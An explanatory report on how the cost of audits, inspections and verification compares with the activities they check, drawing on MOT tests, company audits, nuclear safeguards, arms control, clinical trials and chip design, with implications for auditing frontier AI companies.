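# What checking costs compared with the activity checked: audits, inspections and the evaluation of advanced AI

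## What counts as the cost of a check, and what should it be compared with?

Audits, inspections, laboratory tests and evaluations all check whether something is as its maker claims or as a rule requires. Each takes money and people's time, and this cost can be compared with the activity being checked. Britain's yearly car test is a useful first example because the government has tried to add up what it costs the people who go through it.

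A car needs its first MOT test, named after the old Ministry of Transport, at three years old, and a garage may charge at most £54.85 for it, according to the government's page *Getting an MOT*. In *The Motor Vehicles (Obligatory Tests) Order 2022*, the Department for Transport costed a proposal to delay the first test until the fourth year, using a central estimate of £44 for the fee. It then added some of the costs that the fee leaves out. The test takes about 45 minutes, and the Department valued an owner's free time at £6.32 an hour, so an owner who waits at the garage loses £4.74. The time spent driving there and back (4.2 miles each way, at 30 miles an hour) adds £1.77, for a total of about £50.50. A firm that sends an employee with a van loses more, about £13 of paid time per test on the Department's central figures, or three-tenths of the fee. The Department admitted that several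 of these inputs are close to guesses. The 45 minutes, for instance, is based on anecdotal evidence.

### Terms

A *check* is any act of finding out whether an activity or product is as claimed or required. The *checker* carries it out, and the *checked party* is the person or body whose activity the checker examines. Standards bodies call much the same thing "conformity assessment", which, according to BSI, the British standards body, includes testing, inspection, verification and certification.

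*Verification* is narrower. It means establishing whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train an AI model. An *audit* is a structured examination of an organisation's claims, records or practices against a standard, and usually includes many verifications. In AI, an *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do.

Other sources define these terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, uses "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or the organisation behind it, and "assessment" for roughly what this report calls a check. Even among professionals, the vocabulary is fairly new. The international standard that defines conformity assessment terms had no entry for "verification" or "independence" until its second edition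 (ISO 2020).

Checks are also named for who does them. A bakery that weighs its own loaves carries out a first-party check, and a supermarket that weighs the loaves it buys from the bakery carries out a second-party check. A trading standards officer, who neither bakes nor buys the loaves, carries out a *third-party check*, as does the MOT garage. The bakery knows its own ovens best but has the most reason to judge itself leniently. The officer has less reason to be lenient but knows less about the bakery, so somebody has to pay for the time an outsider needs to get access and understand how it works.

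### Five costs, and who bears them

The most visible cost of a check is the checker's fee. Car owners pay it for the MOT, and companies under audit commonly pay it too. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that philanthropy and the developers themselves fund most of today's AI assessors, and it lists insurers, a pool run by a regulator and an industry levy among the alternatives. The fee can differ from what the work costs the checker. The NFDA, the trade body for franchised car dealers, points out in *Cost of a car MOT could be hiked* (2025) that the cap on the MOT fee has not changed since April 2010, while labour and equipment have become more expensive. Garages already charging the maximum have had to absorb the increase. A checker may also need to charge for the risk of being held liable. AI auditors are small compared with the companies they examine, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that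 they could face liability far out of proportion to their fees and might reasonably turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside opinion is worth most.

A check also takes up the checked party's own staff time, which tends to go uncounted because nobody sends an invoice for it. Staff have to find the records, arrange access and argue over the draft report. The £13 of an employee's time in the MOT figures is a small example. In a technical company, the auditors will mostly want to talk to the engineers who built the system, and those engineers have other work that only they can do, so their hourly wage understates what the company gives up.

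The cost of delay depends on whether anything has to wait for the check. If the check runs alongside other work that takes at least as long, the schedule does not change. If a product launch waits for the result, the cost is roughly the number of days added multiplied by the value of a day's sales. The checked party bears most of this cost, but its customers bear some because they also wait, and a competitor may gain. Disputes during an audit can add more days, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a route such as arbitration for those that would otherwise hold up the rest of the work.

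The fourth cost is the risk of exposing secrets. An outsider who sees unpublished designs may leak them or later work for a rival. The expected cost is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. A company can reduce this risk at a definite expense. The methods in *Frontier AI Auditing* include clean rooms (isolated environments in which auditors study sensitive material), clean teams (people who see confidential information but stay out of competitive decisions), and dividing an audit so that different auditors see different parts of the company. Dividing the audit probably also makes it less rigorous, because a fault that lies between two parts may fall outside every auditor's share.

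Leaks of confidential information can harm others besides the party being checked. AI companies already withhold details of how someone might misuse their models to make biological or chemical weapons, and the public would suffer if those details got out. Checkers also have secrets to protect, because if an auditor publishes every method, the next company can prepare for those specific checks.

Finally, before the first check can happen, someone has to build the instruments, write the test questions and the standard, and train the people. Operators of lorries and buses contribute to this through a separate, capped charge for the use of a test centre's facilities. In *Changes to HGV, bus and trailer MOT centre service charges* (2025), the government proposed raising that cap for the first time since 2010. The cost per check depends on how many checks share the equipment. A £1 million test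 rig adds £1 million to the cost of a check if it is used once, and £100 if it is used ten thousand times. Car testing can spread such costs over about 28 million MOTs a year, on the Department for Transport's central estimate. A new field has far fewer checks, and its first customers would face a very large bill if they had to cover the whole outlay, so other people may have to pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for an accreditation scheme for AI auditors, and asks philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies to fund studies of how much auditing exists and how good it is.

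### Over what?

The *cost ratio* of a check is its cost divided by some stated quantity. People often leave the quantity unstated, which causes a good deal of disagreement about whether checking is expensive.

The numerator can include the fee alone or all five costs, and it can count one party's costs or everybody's. The Department for Transport put the net benefit of a later first MOT at about £1.03 billion over ten years. Nearly all of that is fees that vehicle owners would no longer pay. Garages would lose the same money, but the Department put no figure on their loss. That is fair if the testers go on to do other useful work, as the assessment assumed they would. If they don't, much of the benefit is just a transfer from garages to vehicle owners. The total also leaves out road safety, which is the purpose of the test, although the Department estimated in the same document that the change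 could raise the collision rate by 1.55 to 1.60%.

There are four main candidates for the denominator. Dividing by the cost of the activity shows how much checking adds to that cost, in proportion. Dividing by revenue gives a sense of whether the organisation can afford the check. The value of the decision is what someone stands to gain by knowing the result before choosing, which is zero if no result could change the choice. Expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by its size. Insurance premiums give a crude market estimate of expected loss, since they also cover the insurer's overheads and profit. A £44 MOT costs a little over 9% of the £478 that the Department took as the average yearly premium for a car.

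Suppose a company spends £4 billion a year, and one of its projects costs £40 million. An audit of the project costs £2 million: £800,000 in fees, £500,000 in staff time, £500,000 in delay, and £200,000 for protecting secrets and a share of the auditor's test equipment. If the project fails badly, it will do £20 billion of damage to the company and everyone else.

| Denominator (invented figures) | Amount | Cost ratio of the £2 million audit |
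|---|---|---|
| Cost of the project | £40 million | 5% |
| Company's yearly spending | £4 billion | 0.05% |
| Loss from a failure | £20 billion | 0.01% |
| Expected loss, if the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 | £20 million | 10% |

The project's manager, who has £40 million and a deadline, can truthfully say that the audit is too expensive, and the finance director, who compares it with £4 billion, that it is negligible. A campaigner who compares it with the £20 billion will find it scandalous that anyone is discussing the price. All three have done the arithmetic correctly. Counting only the fee would lower the first ratio from 5% to 2%, which matters, but using the third row's denominator instead of the first's would lower it by a factor of 500.

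The third row makes the audit look cheapest because it treats the failure as certain. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the audit costs a tenth of the expected loss, which is a larger share than it was of the project's budget. If the chance were one in a hundred, the audit would cost 1% of the expected loss. People arguing about the audit may well agree on its price but disagree on that probability, in which case more precise fee figures won't settle the argument. When deciding whether to buy an audit, it is better to compare its price with the part of the expected loss it would remove. The size of that part depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that a check finds a fault that is there.

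### Average cost and the cost of a little more confidence

In practice the choice is usually whether to check a bit more, but all the ratios so far cover only the choice between the whole check and none. The average cost of the checking already done is a poor guide to whether to do more.

The classic illustration is a test for bowel cancer that looks for hidden blood in the stool. Doctors in the United States used to recommend six of these tests in a row. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, works through the figures from a well-known medical article of 1975. Take 10,000 people, of whom 72 have cancer. One test catches 11 out of 12 cancers, so the first round finds 66 of them, at a cost of $77,550, or $1,175 each. People who tested negative then take the test again. If the rounds are independent, each one finds 11/12 of the cancers that remain, so the number found in round *n*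 is

72 × (11/12) × (1/12)^(*n*−1).

That gives 5.5 cancers in the second round, 0.46 in the third, and about 0.0003 in the sixth. The cost of a round falls much more slowly, from $30,206 for the second to $12,494 for the sixth, partly because healthy people still get false alarms and are sent for follow-up examinations.

| Rounds | Average cost per cancer found so far | Cost per extra cancer found in this round |
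|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| 3 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
| 4 | $2,059 | $469,545 |
| 5 | $2,267 | $4,724,666 |
| 6 | $2,441 | $47,104,652 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for deciding whether to do the sixth round. It rises roughly tenfold with each round after the second, while the middle column makes six rounds look like a bargain. Baker adds that the sixth test costs about $1.25 per person screened and lowers each person's chance of an undetected cancer by about 1 in 38 million. The cost of the same test is therefore $1.25 or $47 million, depending on whether the denominator is people screened or additional cancers found.

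*The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 million that never was* (Brown and Burrows, 1990) disputes the $47 million figure. An obvious weakness is the assumption of independence. A tumour that does not bleed will be missed in every round, and one that bleeds occasionally may be missed several times before a test detects it. If misses tend to repeat in this way, the second round finds fewer cancers than the formula gives, while the sixth might find more, or none at all. The exact figure in the bottom row is therefore unreliable, but the gap between the two columns is a more robust result, and a similar gap appears in current medicine. Newer stool tests that look for DNA cost seven to nine times as much per advanced growth or early cancer detected as a simpler test for blood, according to a study summarised by the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2025). Each *additional* early cancer they found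 cost more than $700,000, which is 30 to 40 times the cost of an early cancer found by the simpler test. Those figures assume that 60% of people with a positive result go on to have a colonoscopy. If only 30% do, the cost of an additional early cancer found with one of the DNA tests rises above $1.4 million.

Each further gain in assurance from an audit also costs more, though assurance can't be counted as neatly as cancers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies and predicts that the higher ones will cost more and take longer, because auditors must confirm more for themselves. At a low level, they can accept the company's account of which systems it has and look for honest errors in it. The highest levels aim to rule out deception, so auditors must satisfy themselves that the company has shown them every relevant system and every training run (the computation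 that produces a model). Confirming one more item on the company's own list does very little to establish that the list is complete.

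## How much do established fields spend on checking?

Few fields publish the cost of additional assurance, so almost all the available figures are averages, such as a year's audit fees divided by a year's sales. They still give a sense of scale. Across company accounts, nuclear safeguards, arms control, clinical trials and chip design, the ratio ranges from less than 0.01% to more than 50%, though some of that variation comes from different choices about what to count.

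### Company accounts

Public companies in the United States must have an outside auditor examine their accounts every year. They paid $18.7 billion for this in the 2025 financial year, according to *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), a review by Ideagen, which sells data on auditors. The 6,674 companies that reported a fee paid an average of $2.8 million, but most paid much less, because a few very large companies account for much of the total.

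The best recent comparison of audit fees with revenue covers only large companies. FERF's *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving, and Financial Leaders See Room*, from the research arm of an association of finance executives, examines about 470 members of the S&P 500 share index in the 2024 financial year. Companies with revenue of $1 billion to $5 billion paid their auditors 0.116% of it, and those with more than $5 billion paid 0.057%. These percentages include only the fee, not the time of the companies' own accountants.

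The most direct comparison for small companies dates from 2006, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at audit fees. It found that companies worth $75 million or less on the stock market paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, as Fox News reported. Companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, about a ninth as much.

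The $1.14 figure is not a reliable guide to today's price, but small companies probably still pay a much larger share of their revenue than large ones. Ideagen's *Smaller reporting company, smaller audit bill*, using data from February 2026, gives a median fee of $270,231 for "smaller reporting companies", a legal category with lighter disclosure rules. It gives no revenue figures, but a company with annual sales of $25 million would spend 1.1% of its revenue on that fee. Life sciences companies pay the most relative to revenue, according to Ideagen's *Audit Fee Trends*, but the ratio means little for those that have no product on sale yet and therefore no revenue.

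### Section 404

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which added checks on companies' internal controls, the routines meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess these controls. Section 404(b) requires the auditor of a larger company to test them as well and give an opinion on them.

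Auditors don't normally bill for this opinion separately, so its price has to be estimated from comparisons. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) followed 98 companies that outgrew their exemption from section 404(b) between 2020 and 2022. In the first year the requirement applied, their total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies asked their auditors to start early, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after.

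Growing companies pay higher audit fees anyway, which could account for some of the increase. GAO therefore ran a regression on the 96 companies that had revenue, controlling for revenue and calendar year. Fees were 19% higher with the duty than without it. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all public companies, and every company in it had changed status, so the result is weak evidence about companies that stay small.

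The audit fee is only about half of what section 404 costs companies. In a survey published in 2013 and cited by GAO, companies reported average yearly costs of $676,000 in audit fees for section 404 (48% of the total), $434,000 in their own staff's time, $208,000 for outside consultants and $83,000 for everything else. The survey covers roughly the 2007 and 2008 financial years, and many companies did not answer it, so the proportions are more useful than the dollar amounts.

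Internal costs rise with company size, but far more slowly than revenue. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, which GAO also cites, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Spending $1 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, while spending $1.8 million is 0.009% for one with revenue of $20 billion. At the other extreme, a biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Small biotechnology companies have told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, that they would otherwise spend such money on scientists and clinical trials.

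Small companies may also require more audit work for their size. One study in GAO's review found that large companies could afford more sophisticated controls, which reduced their auditors' work, while auditors of small companies might need to do more testing.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear facilities to confirm that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept these inspections, known as safeguards. *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (Shea, 2006) puts the agency's spending on nuclear verification in 2005 at $121.1 million. The world had about 443 nuclear power plants at the time, so the agency spent about $273,000 per plant. This figure is crude because inspections are optional in the countries with recognised nuclear arsenals,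 which have many of those plants, and because the agency also has to cover other sites, such as fuel factories.

Shea suggests paying for more safeguards with a levy on nuclear electricity, and calculates that 1% of nuclear generating costs in the United States would raise $700 million a year. At that rate, a levy of 0.17% on American plants alone would have paid for the agency's inspections worldwide. But his figure implies a base of about $70 billion, or 9 cents for each of the roughly 780 billion kilowatt-hours American reactors produced a year. That is suspiciously high for generating costs and close to what customers paid for their electricity, so it is safer to treat 0.17% as a share of the electricity's retail value. The share would be higher if measured against generating costs, and lower if the base included nuclear electricity from the rest of the world.

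The $121.1 million also excludes what inspections cost governments and plant operators, including some of the expense of installing the agency's equipment. Member states also contribute extra money and expertise. The United States alone gave $19.1 million for safeguards in 2006 on top of its ordinary dues.

### Arms control

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) concluded that verification costs would not wipe out the savings from five arms accords the United States was negotiating or ratifying with the Soviet Union. It estimated that the United States would spend $645 million to $3.03 billion once, plus $190 million to $660 million a year. Some other estimates put the cost of verification at billions of dollars a year. The report expected the accords to eventually save about $9.2 billion a year, nearly all of it from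 START, which covered long-range nuclear weapons, and the Conventional Forces in Europe treaty, which covered tanks, artillery and aircraft.

The yearly costs were therefore 2 to 7% of the yearly savings. The one-time costs were 7 to 33% of one year's savings. Most of them would come in the first two or three years, while the savings might take about five years to reach their full level. The Congressional Budget Office warned that the treaties could cost more than they saved for the first year or so.

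A lot of this money was for disarming rather than checking. START's one-time costs were $410 million to $1.83 billion, of which $260 million to $1.09 billion was for destroying American equipment, such as blowing up missile silos and cutting the launch tubes out of submarines. Without that work, the one-time costs fall to between $150 million and $740 million.

The yearly costs are closer to the cost of checking alone, and most of them came from being inspected. The Congressional Budget Office's items for START add up to between $61 million and $285 million a year that the United States would spend on hosting Soviet inspectors, and between $28 million and $82 million a year on sending its own inspectors to the Soviet Union. Sending ten people to a Warsaw Pact base at short notice cost $22,000 to $115,000 in staff and flights. The host had to escort its visitors, cover up equipment they had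 no right to see, and sometimes pay a private factory for lost output.

Protecting secrets could cost more than the monitoring equipment. An earlier treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, let Soviet inspectors stay permanently outside a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. The US government reportedly spent about $100 million protecting communications in the area from eavesdropping. The Congressional Budget Office put the total cost of setting up the Magna site at $105 million to $110 million, so communications security may have accounted for nearly all of that cost. At the matching Soviet site in Votkinsk, the Americans used an X-ray machine that cost about $40 million, including its development. The Soviet inspectors in Utah had no such machine and inspected by eye.

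The 2 to 7% depends on leaving out the cost of satellites, which is the largest omission. The United States already spent many billions of dollars a year on satellites and other remote monitoring, much more than on-site inspection would cost, but it also used them for general intelligence. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that continuous coverage of the Earth would take roughly 15 to 32 imaging satellites, depending on their altitude, and add $5 billion to $15 billion a year, which would cancel at least half of the savings and possibly all of them. The Office thought the government was unlikely to buy many more satellites for verification, so its decision to charge none to the treaties is defensible.

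The savings depend on a similar judgement. Relations with the Soviet Union were improving quickly, and the United States might have cut its forces without any treaty, in which case the treaties saved little or nothing. The Congressional Budget Office replied that the Soviet Union was unlikely to destroy thousands of tanks unless a treaty required it, and that the United States might not make large cuts without that assurance. For chemical weapons, the office reasoned the opposite way. Congress had already ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, at a cost of $3.4 billion or more, so the office did not count any of that as a cost of the agreement. Including it would have more than doubled the highest estimate of one-time costs for all five accords.

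### Clinical trials and chip design

Commercial sponsors of clinical trials send monitors to the hospitals and clinics that treat the patients. The monitors check that staff are following the trial's plan and compare the data reported to the sponsor with the patients' medical records (source data verification). In *Examination of Clinical Trial Costs and Barriers for Drug Development*, a study for the US Department of Health and Human Services, Sertkaya and colleagues (2014) estimated that site monitoring accounts for 9 to 14% of the cost of a trial, depending on the phase. The share spent on source data verification alone is harder to establish, because monitors often do it on the same visits as their other work. Researchers have also run trials to test whether less monitoring would be enough.

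Chip design has by far the highest ratio of the five. Before a company sends a design to the factory, its engineers simulate it and try to prove that it behaves as specified. The usual source is a survey that Wilson Research Group conducts for Siemens EDA. In its 2010s rounds, verification took a little over half of the time on an average project. Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it benefits if customers see verification as a large and growing problem. The answers are also engineers' own estimates, and designing is hard to separate from checking when the same person writes, tests and fixes a circuit. These problems don't show that the figure is wrong, but they make small changes between rounds unreliable.

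### What moves the ratio

Fixed costs explain a good part of the difference between small and large companies. If a check costs a fixed amount *F* plus a share *v* of revenue *R*, the cost ratio is

*F*/*R* + *v*.

Suppose that *F* is $200,000 and *v* is 0.12%. A company with revenue of $20 million then spends 1.12% of its revenue on the check, and a company with revenue of $2 billion spends 0.13%. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two companies is about as large as the one GAO found in 2006.

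Fixed costs do not explain why the ratio halves again among very large companies, because at revenue of $2 billion they are only 0.01% of revenue. The work itself must be growing more slowly than sales. FERF attributes audit costs mainly to the number of transactions, the complexity of the business, the state of its controls and the number of places it operates in. Even these factors raise costs less than proportionally. In the Protiviti survey that GAO cites, companies with ten or more locations spent about $1.6 million a year on internal compliance, compared with $700,000 for companies with one.

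The ratio can also change because the activity being checked grows or shrinks. In the 2022 financial year, average audit fees rose by 11%, to $2.24 million, while fees per million dollars of revenue fell by 6%, as Brasseur reported in *AA report* (2023). Revenue had grown faster than fees. Whether auditing became more expensive that year therefore depends on whether its cost is measured in dollars or relative to revenue.

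How much a field spends on checking seems to depend on how much of the loss from a failure falls on whoever pays for the checks. Chip design spends a relatively large amount. A fault discovered after manufacture can mean a new set of masks (the stencils for printing the circuit) and months of delay, and the company that skimped on verification pays for much of that itself. Nuclear safeguards guard against the worst failure of the five fields, yet their ratio of checking costs to the cost of the activity checked is among the lowest. A likely reason is that no single government would suffer all the harm from a missed bomb programme, while each sees its own contribution to the IAEA as an expense.

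The ratio can change suddenly when a company crosses a legal threshold, even though its accounts are no riskier that day. A company normally becomes subject to section 404(b) once outside investors hold at least $75 million of its shares and its yearly revenue reaches $100 million, or once they hold $700 million of its shares, whatever its revenue. Newly listed companies can delay this for up to five years if their revenue stays below $1.235 billion.

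People also disagree about whether the cost of meeting a legal duty stays the same when the duty doesn't change. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. That is about $300 an hour in 2012 and $375 in 2024, so if the figures are comparable, most of the increase came from extra hours. The member blamed the board that oversees auditors, but board officials replied that its standard had not changed since 2007. Both could be right if the board's inspectors now expect more paperwork under the same standard, though the officials say their approach has been consistent too.

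During the 1970s, American policy was that verification of arms control treaties should be "adequate", meaning that it would detect any violation large enough to matter militarily. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, under which the United States should sign a treaty only if it was very likely or certain to detect violations. Satellites could largely meet the first standard, but the second led the United States to press for inspectors on the ground, whose cost the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1990.

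Two of the five accords show how much a stricter standard of verification can cost. They limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States had left them unratified since the 1970s because it doubted that Soviet compliance could be verified. Distant seismic stations could measure the size of a test with a typical error of 50% or more. A cable buried near the bomb could reduce the error to about 30%. The Congressional Budget Office expected on-site checks of this kind to cost the United States $50 million to $100 million a year. The estimate covered perhaps two to six Soviet tests a year and the American tests that Soviet inspectors would monitor. The treaties would save nothing, so the ratio of cost to savings is infinite. Experience at the test sites might eventually make the seismic stations as accurate as the cable, but the Office assumed that on-site measurements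 would continue, if only for their symbolic value.

### Normal and adequate

In most of these fields, bargaining, habit and legal thresholds determine spending on checking. Using one of these ratios as a benchmark for a new field, such as the 0.1% of revenue that listed companies spend on audits, would be justified only if somebody had shown that this amount buys enough assurance.

According to Shea's account of the safeguards budget, IAEA staff estimate each year what the required inspections will cost, but their guidance sometimes reflects "what the Director General senses the traffic will bear". Shea writes that governments resist increases because they have other uses for the money and because a stronger agency might one day act against their interests. They also want spending on safeguards to stay in some balance with the agency's technical aid to poorer countries. These are understandable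 reasons for a budget of $121 million, but they are unrelated to the chance of missing a bomb programme.

Audit fees also depend partly on bargaining. At least one company in FERF's survey put its audit out to tender, kept the same auditor, and got 25 to 30% off the fee. Either the old fee included a comfortable margin or the new one pays for less work, but which of these happened can't be determined from the ratio.

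Evidence on results is a better guide, but it is mixed. GAO describes a 2023 study of 106 companies subject to section 404(b), half of which later had to correct their published accounts. Auditors had warned of bad controls at 34% of the companies that made corrections, either during the period of the errors or the year before, while the other 66% had received clean opinions. Among companies with reliable accounts, about 6% had received a warning. A warning is therefore informative, but its absence is weak reassurance. The companies studied were large, and their audits were normal by the usual ratios.

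Comparing companies with and without the auditor's opinion also doesn't show how many errors the opinion prevents. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of the small exempt companies made a material correction to their accounts each year, against 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that had to buy the opinion. The rate was 1.5% for the largest companies, which also had to buy it, and 4% for newly listed ones, which were exempt. Because the groups differ in age, size and complexity, the opinion could be preventing many errors or very few. A low correction rate might also mean that errors went undetected.

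Chip designers can tell more clearly whether their checking worked, because the finished chip either works or does not. In the 2024 Siemens EDA survey, only 14% of projects got a working chip at the first attempt. The industry spends about half its effort on checking and still misses faults in most projects. That may be sensible if further checking would cost more than making the chip again.

| Check | Cost counted | Divided by | Ratio | Source and year | Left out |
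|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, S&P 500 companies with revenue of $1–5 billion | Audit fee | Revenue | 0.116% | FERF, financial year 2024 | Company's own staff time |
| Audit, S&P 500 companies with revenue above $5 billion | Audit fee | Revenue | 0.057% | FERF, financial year 2024 | Company's own staff time |
| Audit, companies worth $75 million or less | Audit fee | Revenue | 1.14% | GAO, reported by Fox News, 2006 | Company's own staff time |
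| Auditor's opinion on controls, first year | Rise in audit fee | Previous year's fee | 13% (median) | GAO, companies losing exemption in 2020–2022 | Internal costs; fee rises in the years before and after |
| Internal section 404 work, company with revenue of $20 billion | $1.8 million | Revenue | 0.009% (own arithmetic, illustrative revenue) | Protiviti, cited by GAO, 2023 | Audit fee |
| Nuclear safeguards worldwide | $121.1 million | Value of US nuclear electricity, about $70 billion | 0.17% (own arithmetic) | Shea, 2005 spending | Costs to governments and operators; electricity outside the US |
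| Five arms accords, yearly | $190–660 million | Yearly savings of $9.2 billion | 2–7% (own arithmetic) | Congressional Budget Office, 1990 forecast | Satellites; one-time costs |
| Five arms accords, one-time | $645 million–3.03 billion, including weapons destruction | One year's savings of $9.2 billion | 7–33% (own arithmetic) | Congressional Budget Office, 1990 forecast | Satellites; destruction of chemical weapons |
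| Clinical trial monitoring | Site monitoring | Cost of the trial | 9–14% | Sertkaya and colleagues, 2014 | Separate share for source data verification |
| Chip verification | Verification time | Project time | A little over half | Wilson Research Group for Siemens EDA, 2010s | Software and computing costs |

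## Why is checking sometimes much cheaper than doing the work, and sometimes dearer?

Bargaining and legal thresholds explain only part of why those ratios vary. They also vary because some work is inherently much easier to check than to do, and some is much harder.

### Hard to find, easy to confirm

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn takes 22 divisions before reaching 83, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a public challenge, using computing time equal to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second. Similarly, a hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid only means making sure that each of its 27 rows, columns and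 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether a computer can also *solve* all of these problems quickly is an open question, known as P versus NP. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either, but researchers have tried for several decades to find a fast method for ordinary computers and failed.

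The definition of NP requires short, easily checked proofs only for "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but if the puzzle has none, there may be no comparably short way to show it. Auditors and inspectors often have the harder task of showing that something is absent. An auditor can prove that a company's accounts contain a forged invoice by finding one, but would have to check every invoice to prove that there are none.

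A checker who can ask questions can sometimes do better. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. She will always be right if the colours differ, but she can only guess if they are the same, and her chance of guessing right in 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If she gets all 20 right, he can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

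Adi Shamir, building on work by several colleagues, proved in 1990 that this approach lets a fast verifier check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. For example, the verifier could check that a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, a claim that probably has no short written proof. (Proposals to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge borrow from this work.) The verifier must question a strong enough prover and toss coins that the prover cannot predict, since a friend who could see the coin would pass every round even if both balls were red. The prover may also need enormous computing power to answer honestly.

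All of these results concern claims with an exact meaning. The verifier needs a rule that settles, for any possible answer, whether to accept it. It can check proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, but there is no such rule for "this company is well run". People may still find it easier to recognise a well-run company than to run one, but no theorem guarantees this, so it has to be tested by observation.

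A recent proof about Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages, shows how much can depend on the specification. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), AI agents at Google DeepMind took four weeks to write more than six million lines of proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Human experts reviewed every specification, because Lean can't check whether it describes what users need. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. People therefore have to judge about one line for every 250 that the computer checks, but a mistake in those lines could make the rest irrelevant. Even a careful specification may leave something out, because, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application. DeepMind did not disclose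 what the project cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, so outsiders can't calculate a cost ratio.

### How many items to sample

Most checkers have no proof to look at. They examine some of the items and draw conclusions about the rest. If a share *f* of the items is faulty, an item picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* items picked independently are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one faulty item is therefore

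1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

For this chance to reach 95%, (1 − *f*)^*n* has to fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*).

Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* when *f* is small, the answer is roughly 3/*f*.

| Share of items that are faulty | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample for a 99% chance | Cost of the 95% sample at £10 an item |
|---|---|---|---|
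| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | £2,990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | £29,950 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million | About £30 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more checking, but looking for a fault that is ten times rarer requires ten times as much. This holds whether the items are invoices or an AI model's answers.

The total number of items does not appear in the formula. An auditor needs to check about 299 invoices whether the company has 100,000 of them or ten million, which is probably one reason audit fees grow more slowly than revenue. But the auditor has to tolerate the same share of errors in both companies, and 1% of ten million is 100,000 bad invoices. A clean sample of 299 shows only that the auditor would probably have found a faulty invoice if 1% or more were faulty, not that every invoice is sound.

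The formula also requires the draws to be independent and representative. If all the forged invoices come from one branch and the auditor samples a different branch, the auditor learns nothing about the forgeries from 299 clean invoices. Repeating a bowel cancer test that detects blood has the same weakness when a tumour does not bleed.

The checker must also recognise a fault on seeing it. If a check catches only half of the faulty items it examines, the sample has to be twice as large, and if it can't detect a certain kind of fault at all, no sample is large enough. Planting known faults can show how many a check catches. DeepMind's researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and, as ETV Bharat reports, their system proved each time that the altered code was insecure. This is encouraging, but two bugs are a small sample. A method that caught only a quarter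 of such bugs would still catch both one time in 16.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to be so reliable that testing can't confirm that they are. Engineers have traditionally required computers that control aircraft or nuclear reactors to have a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated what it would take to confirm such a figure by running the system and waiting for it to fail.

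At one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, the average wait for a failure is ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Ten copies running at once would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten. One failure is also too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. By the sampling formula, a tester would need about three billion missions without a failure, or some 3.4 million years of running time.

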